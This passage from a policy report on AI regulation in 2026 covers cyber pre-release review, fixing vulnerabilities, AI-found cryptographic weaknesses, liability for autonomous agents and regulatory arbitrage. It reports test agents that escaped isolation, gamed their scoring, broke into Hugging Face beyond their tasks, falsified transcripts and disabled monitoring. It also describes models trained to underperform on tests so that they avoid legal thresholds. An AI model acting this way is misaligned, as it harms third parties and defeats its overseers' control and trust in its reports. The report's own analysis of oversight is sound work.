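2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
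4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The order also states that nothing in this section of it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without pointing to a statute, which the order does not do.

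The order also requires officials to set up a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to fix first. Prosecutors must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

The procedure relies heavily on the NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American networks. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to fail them. Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend, because companies wanted to know early whether models under development would likely meet it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported.

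#### A model that is dangerous only in biology

The order would miss a model that gave expert help with growing viruses but was poor at hacking. It would score low on the benchmark, so its developer would have no reason to offer it for review. The genome model Evo 2 is an extreme example because it cannot write a computer program.

This matters less for the leading general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many tasks together. A cyber test will therefore pick up some models that also raise biological concerns, but only by coincidence. A developer could weaken the link between cyber and biological ability by training a model mainly on scientific text.

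A separate programme could fill part of the gap. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with companies to test models before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements cover frontier capabilities and their national security implications. The centre's remit includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, but these agreements are voluntary too.

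### The framework since August

The White House finished the framework in early August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers as unknown.

Most of what is known comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose "national security risks", but that the last two criteria are not clearly defined. During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they would release.

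"National security risks" could easily include help with biological weapons, so the framework may be broader than the order's cyber benchmark. But there is no public sign that officials have designated a model because of its biological abilities, and the order doesn't provide for testing those abilities.

The framework is also narrower than the order because it exempts open models, an exemption that Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. From a safety point of view, this is backwards, because a check before release is worth more for an open-weight model, which the company cannot recall. The best argument for the exemption is that reviewing American open models would do nothing about equally capable Chinese ones. That is a reason to doubt how much a review could achieve, but it doesn't justify skipping the review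 for a model that is ahead of its foreign rivals.

Federal policy widened somewhat in September, when six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed another voluntary agreement, a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pact as a continuation of self-regulation.

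#### How voluntary is it?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

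This is good evidence that a company would have found it risky to refuse, but weaker evidence about the framework, which officials did not finish until August. Developers face some of the pressure of a licensing system, but without the protections it normally includes: a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal.

Companies also restrict models under their own policies. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cyber threshold and that only trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

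### Finding flaws and fixing them

A review before release helps defenders only if it gives them enough time to repair their software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some signatories sell cyber defences, but figures from 2026 support their concern about repairs.

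By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

That stable percentage still implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. But attackers leave about 70 recorded flaws unused for each one they exploit, so they are not limited by a shortage of known flaws. Defenders would gain a lot by first fixing the 1.4% that attackers will exploit, but they cannot reliably predict which flaws those are.

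Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models gives a more direct measure of repair. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of

217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

The true fix rate is probably higher, because some reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still listed as open. Even if it were five times as high, almost four in five flaws would remain unfixed.

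Microsoft, by contrast, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. So AI can speed up repairs as well as discovery, at least for a company with thousands of engineers. Volunteers who maintain a free software library may not be able to check a hundred reports, let alone write the fixes.

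Users must then install each fix. In October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws found with AI's help. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites for fear that attackers would strike before the fixes were installed.

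On this evidence, repair is a tighter bottleneck than the model for flaws already reported. The model may still be the bottleneck for attacks, because writing an exploit takes skill that the leading models increasingly have. A 30-day delay would help a large company prepare but would make little difference to a backlog of thousands of reports.

The Cyber Resilience Act is better aimed at repair, although its main duties do not start until December 2027. It exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which often needs the most help. A company that builds such software into a product must fix flaws in it and report them to the maintainer, so some of the work will fall on businesses that can afford it. Money for maintainers would help sooner. Flaws are already found much faster than they are repaired, yet the June order directed officials only to look for existing grants that could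 support AI tools for detecting them.

### The cryptography findings

Some flaws cannot be repaired with a software update. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but did not publish the methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American *post-quantum* standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

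The usual practice of telling the maker about a flaw and publishing it after a fix works poorly when the flaw is in an algorithm, because the algorithm may be part of millions of products from thousands of companies, and replacing it can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to switch, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

#### Did any rule require this?

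No American rule appears to have required the companies to report the weaknesses. The June order's clearinghouse and model reviews are voluntary. SB 53 and the AI Act require developers to report certain serious incidents, but discovering a mathematical weakness during a test is not an incident of that kind. A company that has signed the code of practice would have to describe such a model's cyber risks to the AI Office before selling it in Europe. That description would cover the model's abilities, but not necessarily the mathematical weaknesses.

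The companies also seem to have had no legal duty to keep their methods secret. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone produces them, but no comparable law covers cryptography. Export law can restrict sharing code-breaking technology privately with foreigners, though it exempts most published material.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The choices in July and December apparently differed because of how the companies judged the danger, in consultation with the government, rather than because of a rule.

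#### The NSA's request

The government still had considerable influence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. The NSA has also proposed security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The June order could not easily authorize such requirements because it contains a clause against mandatory clearance.

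Secrecy gives organisations time to replace weak algorithms before criminals learn how to attack them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the government should decide who sees such findings and when. But Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

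The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers American banks may help it read foreign messages. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws or keep them for spying, but the process binds agencies rather than companies. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers the process unbalanced and wants NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

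The NSA's proposals are AI-specific, so a university mathematician who found the same weakness without an AI company's help could presumably publish it. A technology-neutral rule would cover the mathematician too, but it would restrict a whole academic field that makes cryptography safer by publishing attacks on it. Because other laboratories could quickly repeat the work, a short delay for a specific dangerous method is easier to justify than a general halt to research.

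The more useful duties would fall on the organisations that still rely on the weak algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards. In Europe, NIS2 already requires operators to have a policy on cryptography, and the Cyber Resilience Act will bar companies from selling products with known exploitable flaws. But a hospital or a software company cannot easily decide what to replace first until somebody tells it which algorithms are weak.

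## Which rules apply to AI systems that act without human direction?

Laws against hacking are written for cases in which a person decides to break in. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. It was unclear whom a prosecutor could charge, and no agency had been responsible for checking beforehand whether OpenAI could contain its agents.

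Biosecurity and cybersecurity agencies can mostly adapt their existing rules. When AI tools produced toxin designs that screening software missed, developers updated the software, and suppliers kept checking DNA orders as before. A flaw in a web server is the same whether a person or a model finds it, so the maker's duty to fix it still makes sense.

Loss of control over an AI system may not involve a pathogen or a flawed product. Officials would have to check, sometimes before the system's release, whether it follows its instructions, whether it conceals what it does, and whether its operators can stop it.

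Financial regulators have some experience with systems that act without human direction. In 2012 a faulty automated trading system cost the American broker Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes, and the company was later fined for lacking the controls that brokers must place on such systems. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. But a trading program can only place and cancel orders, so regulators know what kinds of failure to expect. An AI agent with a computer can do almost anything a person can do with one, and no financial regulator is responsible for that whole range of actions.

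### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. On 8 July, OpenAI started an evaluation of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, which ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products. The agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with each other.

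About 1,200 of the AI agents nevertheless found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. On 11 July about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, although early accounts said they wanted to steal the answers.

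Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that they were its own. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, argues that regulators should therefore look at the whole system through which a model can act, rather than at the model alone. The test results support him. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. Suppose an evaluator ran 20 agents separately and each had a 3.5% chance of doing something similar. The chance of seeing nothing would be

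(1 − 0.035)^20 ≈ 0.49

or about even. In practice the evaluator would probably have seen even less, because the agents joined after finding each other's messages, and an agent running alone would have had no one to join.

METR's investigators had no legal powers. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts METR evaluated.

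METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. An investigation could take months, and a company can currently refuse to take part.

### Rules before and after the attack

Several laws applied to OpenAI in July, but most of them only allow a court to act once something has gone wrong.

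| Rule | Who has duties | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal computer-crime law | People who intentionally break in | Threat of punishment | No charges reported by mid-October |
| California computer-crime law | People who knowingly break in or cause a break-in | Threat of punishment or a lawsuit | Nonprofit's lawsuit in September |
| Public nuisance and unfair competition law | Businesses in California | No duty to report or seek approval | State's lawsuit in November |
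| Negligence law | Anyone who owes others reasonable care | Care required, but nobody checks | Possible claim for damages |
| State frontier-AI laws | Large AI developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Duty to report is doubtful |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Optional test of cyber skills | No duties |

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident that leaves it unclear whether the break-in had to be reported. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody could be sure that the break-in met this test without the details that a report would have supplied.

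#### Can prosecutors charge anyone?

Courts have applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to a runaway program before. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he had planned. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. The OpenAI incident differs because nobody there appears to have intended the entry.

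Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*) that he would not use the Act as it stands for such incidents. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the Senate that if the reports on the incident said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment with a confession.

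Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, thinks that a company can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic's models had also entered three organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity evaluations. But knowing that agents sometimes break out, without knowing that they are breaking into a particular company, is closer to recklessness, which may not be enough for a conviction under the parts of the Act that require intent.

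Legislators could fill this gap with an AI-specific law or a technology-neutral one. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the Act to "AI agent operators", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, writing about a 1990 British law, asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. Such an offence could be technology-neutral and cover a self-copying program like Morris's. It would need to cover testing as well as release, because OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

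#### California's lawsuits

Civil courts don't always require proof of intent. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. This AI-specific addition to technology-neutral law removes one defense, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the access. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

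The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, avoids most of that difficulty. It argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and good at hacking, removed their safeguards for testing, used a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times.

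The complaint alleges that the testing is a *public nuisance*, a doctrine courts have long used against activities that endanger a community. It also alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its precautions. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

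Nuisance law works better against a continuing danger than a finished crime, and a judge can order a company to change how it tests. Bonta will still have to show that the danger is substantial and affects the public, even though the best-known attack was on one company. Another drawback is that, under the claim about misleading statements, a company that had promised less about safety would be less liable.

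### Is older law enough?

California Attorney General Bonta's case illustrates the advantages of technology-neutral law. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the state's existing prohibitions on harming the public apply to OpenAI's technology, even though it may be new. Similarly, a zoo is responsible if its tiger escapes, and a court can decide this without knowing how tigers think. Negligence and nuisance law also don't require a definition of AI or a compute threshold, and they apply to internal tests as well as products.

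Product liability is less useful here because strict liability for defective products fits an unreleased model badly. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 includes negligence and strict liability claims over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026), but ChatGPT is sold to the public. Negligence law does not require a product to have been released. However, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and Hugging Face's main costs may have been for investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its systems. Courts also impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, but mainly when they cause physical harm.

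All these laws existed when OpenAI began the test, and they did not prevent the attack. They may take longer to have an effect, as lawsuits make other developers more careful. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped, but no court had ordered it to.

Older law also depends on somebody finding out what happened. Hugging Face could not identify the attacker, and outsiders know much of what they do only because OpenAI chose to publish it. The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that share most attract the most scrutiny, which gives companies a reason to stay silent.

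On this evidence, older law can make a developer responsible for its agents, but it gives outsiders little chance to prevent an attack. A reporting duty would fill much of that gap at low cost. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and to report regularly on models they use only internally. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, since a company that must report its findings may otherwise choose not to look for problems. If the state is right about the warning signs, reporting could have alerted officials before 11 July, although they would still have needed the expertise to recognise the danger.

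### The power to order a shutdown

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to switch them off. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

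A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order up to $20 million a day. Over a year, the larger penalty would come to

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.

The bill would have done little to stop the July attack. By the time Hugging Face announced the intrusion, most of the agents involved had stopped running, and officials would not have known which company to send an order to. An order could have been more useful later, if officials had wanted OpenAI to suspend similar tests until it fixed its test environment.

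A switch is also useful only if operators know when to use it. According to Boone, Bonta said OpenAI found in the autumn that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Requiring monitoring that agents cannot alter may therefore matter more than the switch itself. A switch would not work on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

A separate argument for the bill concerns due process. According to Lawfare, Rozenshtein thinks export controls, such as the June order against Anthropic, already work as a kill switch, with serious due process problems. A statute could define an emergency, require evidence and let the company appeal. Whether this bill would do so depends heavily on the rules the cybersecurity agency writes. The agency knows a lot about intrusions but has less experience with how developers train models, and a loss of control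 need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might sabotage its developer's safety research.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons raise a different problem because they can cause harm without malfunctioning. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines them by the lack of human intervention, and its definition does not mention AI.

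International humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces fight, is also technology-neutral. Whether they use a rifle or a drone that picks its own targets, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties bind states and people, not machines, and some governments think this leaves a gap in accountability, according to bdnews24 (2026).

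The law of war has a gap similar to the one in hacking law. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether an attack is lawful, so using a highly unpredictable weapon may already be illegal. But suppose a weapon works well for months and then kills a group of farmers. The state may owe compensation, but a war-crimes court usually needs proof that someone acted intentionally or at least recklessly, and it may be that no one did.

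#### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The UN and the Red Cross want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those meant to target people (Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026)). Diplomats have also drafted a requirement for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported.

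The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that decisions need consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

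The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one. These states could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions did in 1997 and 2008. But the United States and Russia never joined those treaties, and if the largest military powers also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

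#### American policy

The US Defense Department has its own rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test them realistically, and senior officials must review most new types before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including certain human-supervised defences, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

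This rule about autonomous behaviour applies before anyone uses the system, and civilian law has few rules like it. But it is internal policy, so the department can change it or waive parts of it without asking Congress.

Civilian AI laws usually leave these decisions to the military. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence, South Korea's AI law has a similar exclusion, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities. An American military hacking agent that attacked the wrong network, as OpenAI's agents did, would therefore fall outside the directive and most civilian AI laws. Humanitarian law would apply if the agent was part of an armed conflict, but its rules on attacks may not cover an intrusion that only copies data.

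## Where are the gaps between regimes, and can they be exploited?

A military hacking agent is one of several kinds of AI system that most of these regimes don't cover. The table shows how four bodies of rules apply to five kinds of system, as of December 2026. "Binding" means the system's developer or supplier has an enforceable duty intended to limit severe harm to others. This excludes laws that only punish an attacker and rules about a product's own security. A "restricted user" is a weapons maker or other recipient that catch-all controls single out.

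| Kind of system | EU AI Act | US export controls | US research policy and DNA screening | Cyber rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released general-purpose model (closed) | Binding, mainly above 10^25 operations | Binding for sending weights to restricted users; remote access disputed | Absent | Voluntary (US review of cyber skills) |
| Specialised biological model | Absent on the Commission's current reading | Binding for sending unpublished weights to restricted users | Absent, unless an entity of concern takes part in funded work | Absent |
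| Open-weight general-purpose model | Binding, mainly above 10^25 operations | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Model used only inside a company | Binding in some cases, such as when a product depends on it | Binding for sending weights to restricted users | Absent | Voluntary (US review of cyber skills) |
| Military system | Absent | Binding when it goes abroad | Absent | Absent |

The first column applies only to systems with some connection to the EU. The table omits California's SB 53 and similar state laws, which add duties for the largest developers.

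### The most serious gaps

Eleven of the 20 cells contain no rule, but some of these gaps matter much more than others. The empty cells in the biology column are partly deliberate, because the research policy and DNA screening apply later, the first to the laboratory that builds a design and the second to the company that sells it DNA.

The worst case is an open-weight model that designs proteins or genomes, which combines two rows of the table and falls outside all four columns. It is too specialised for the AI Act, and publishing its weights exempts them from export controls. The research policy mostly exempts purely computational work, and the cyber rules don't cover biology. Most of the biological tools in RAND Europe's group of greatest concern were fully open. A privately funded laboratory could download one, buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen, and build one of its designs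 without any review, although criminal law and the controls on listed germs would still apply.

Countries without an AI statute can have a similar gap. Australia decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws, such as those covering privacy, consumers and workplaces. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*, Muhammad Amir objects that none of these laws can screen synthetic DNA or affect an open model running offline. He wants Australia to control the places where a digital design becomes physical, such as DNA suppliers and benchtop synthesisers. This is a good argument for a stronger biosecurity regime but not against technology-neutral law, because a screening requirement is itself technology-neutral.

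The gap for internal models is smaller in the legal text but harder for other regimes to fill. If a company trains a new model and uses it only for research, the AI Act may not apply, and no supplier or customs officer will see the model later. The military gap is different because governments chose to exempt themselves and can close it only by limiting their own armed forces.

### Who exploits the gaps?

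Regulatory arbitrage can involve a change of country, model, legal label or funding. Documenting a case requires showing both that the change happened and that the rule was the reason for it, but evidence of the reason is usually missing.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the most systematic account of how companies might avoid the AI Act. It studies "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, which obeys the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. It covers only tactics that would also save the company money. The savings could be large, since the paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems or add as much as 17% to development costs.

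Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote, so they rely heavily on older cases from other fields, including genetically modified crops in Europe. Their paper came out before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, and most high-risk duties still don't apply. Companies have therefore had little reason to use many of these tactics, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that they never will.

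#### Changing the country

The AI Act covers systems that companies put on the market or into service in the EU, systems whose output people use there, and organisations based there that use AI. Yew and colleagues predict that companies will keep their AI systems outside the EU and send in something that arguably doesn't count as the systems' output.

A company outside the EU could try to avoid the AI Act by putting a person or ordinary software between its AI and its European clients. For example, a recruitment company could use AI to rank applicants for a job in Madrid, have an employee in the same office write the shortlist, and argue that its client received an employee's decision. A video company could run its AI models abroad, pass their results through a simple rule-based program, and send only the final search label to Europe. In both cases, the AI could still cause the harm the Act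 is meant to prevent, especially as people tend to trust AI advice too much.

The Act's preamble addresses some of this by extending the rules to foreign companies that intend the output for use in the EU, but they could still dispute whether an AI system produced the output. Courts may not accept such arguments. When people sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric privacy, the company argued that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

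These tactics matter more for hiring programs than for the most severe risks. The EU's duties on a general-purpose model apply only if its provider puts it on the EU market, so a provider can avoid them by not offering it there. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld some Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though its main worry seems to have been data protection. A company that leaves Europe gives up a lot of revenue, but if someone used a model sold only elsewhere to start an epidemic, the epidemic could still reach Europe.

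Offshore computing is the best documented case of exploiting a gap by changing the country. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips rented time on them abroad, and the United States restricted this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The scale of the practice is not well established. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the agency did not estimate how much computing was involved.

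Chinese developers' next moves can only be predicted for now. The new threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer could rent a smaller amount of computing power at each of several unlinked sites, which might work for training several small models. Training one large model across all the sites would be riskier, because the computers would have to exchange data constantly and officials could then treat the sites as linked.

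#### Changing the model

Yew and colleagues expect some developers to stay below the AI Act's compute threshold by training smaller models or distilling large ones. Others could spread training over so many devices that nobody can easily measure the total compute. Developers could also choose benchmarks on which their model looks weak, or train it to underperform. Researchers have demonstrated the last tactic by fine-tuning open-weight models so that a password controlled how well they did on a test. Volkswagen used a similar tactic in its diesel cars, with software that cut emissions during official tests.

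No public evidence shows that an AI developer has used any of these methods to avoid a legal duty. Some capable models do fall below a legal threshold. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 are under California's 10^26 operations, though many probably still exceed the AI Act's lower figure. But training with less compute saves money whether or not a law has a threshold, so low training compute is weak evidence that a developer meant to avoid the law. Specialisation is also weak evidence, because the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 had obvious scientific reasons to train them on biological data.

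Publishing a model's weights can also reduce its developer's duties. The AI Act lifts only some of the lighter duties for open models, but Yew and colleagues still predict "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption but withholds documentation or releases a model that hardly anyone can afford to run. The benefit is larger in the United States, where published weights are exempt from export controls and the White House's voluntary framework excludes open models entirely. Reddie finds it ironic that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. A developer facing a long federal review could in theory avoid it by publishing its model's weights, which is irreversible, but it would lose much of its income from selling access.

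#### Did users switch when Fable 5 went offline?

Users can change models too. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 offered a rough test of whether they move to less regulated models when a government cuts off a leading one. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June. The next day Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, began offering its new GLM-5.2 model to subscribers, and it published the weights on 16 June. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension had led developers and businesses around the world to reassess their dependence on American technology.

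The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary on its traffic, Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later. The share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

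That conclusion is too strong. Z.ai didn't start from zero, because the commentary's own daily data show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. Total traffic was about 24 trillion tokens a week, so its share was roughly

(63 × 7) / 24,000 ≈ 1.8%

The weekly shares probably left out less-used models. The timing also suggests that developers were reacting more to a new model than to the loss of Fable 5. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM-5.1 handled only 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion the next day, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models still worked, so few users urgently needed to leave.

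The move to open-weight models was also part of a longer trend. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that these models handled 31% of tokens in early December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, although closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by late November Chinese models had led the service for 30 weeks in a row, so their lead began about six weeks before the cut-off. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) attributes their appeal to lower prices, easier fine-tuning and greater control. The order may have sped up the shift, but these figures can't show that it did. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so other businesses probably moved more slowly.

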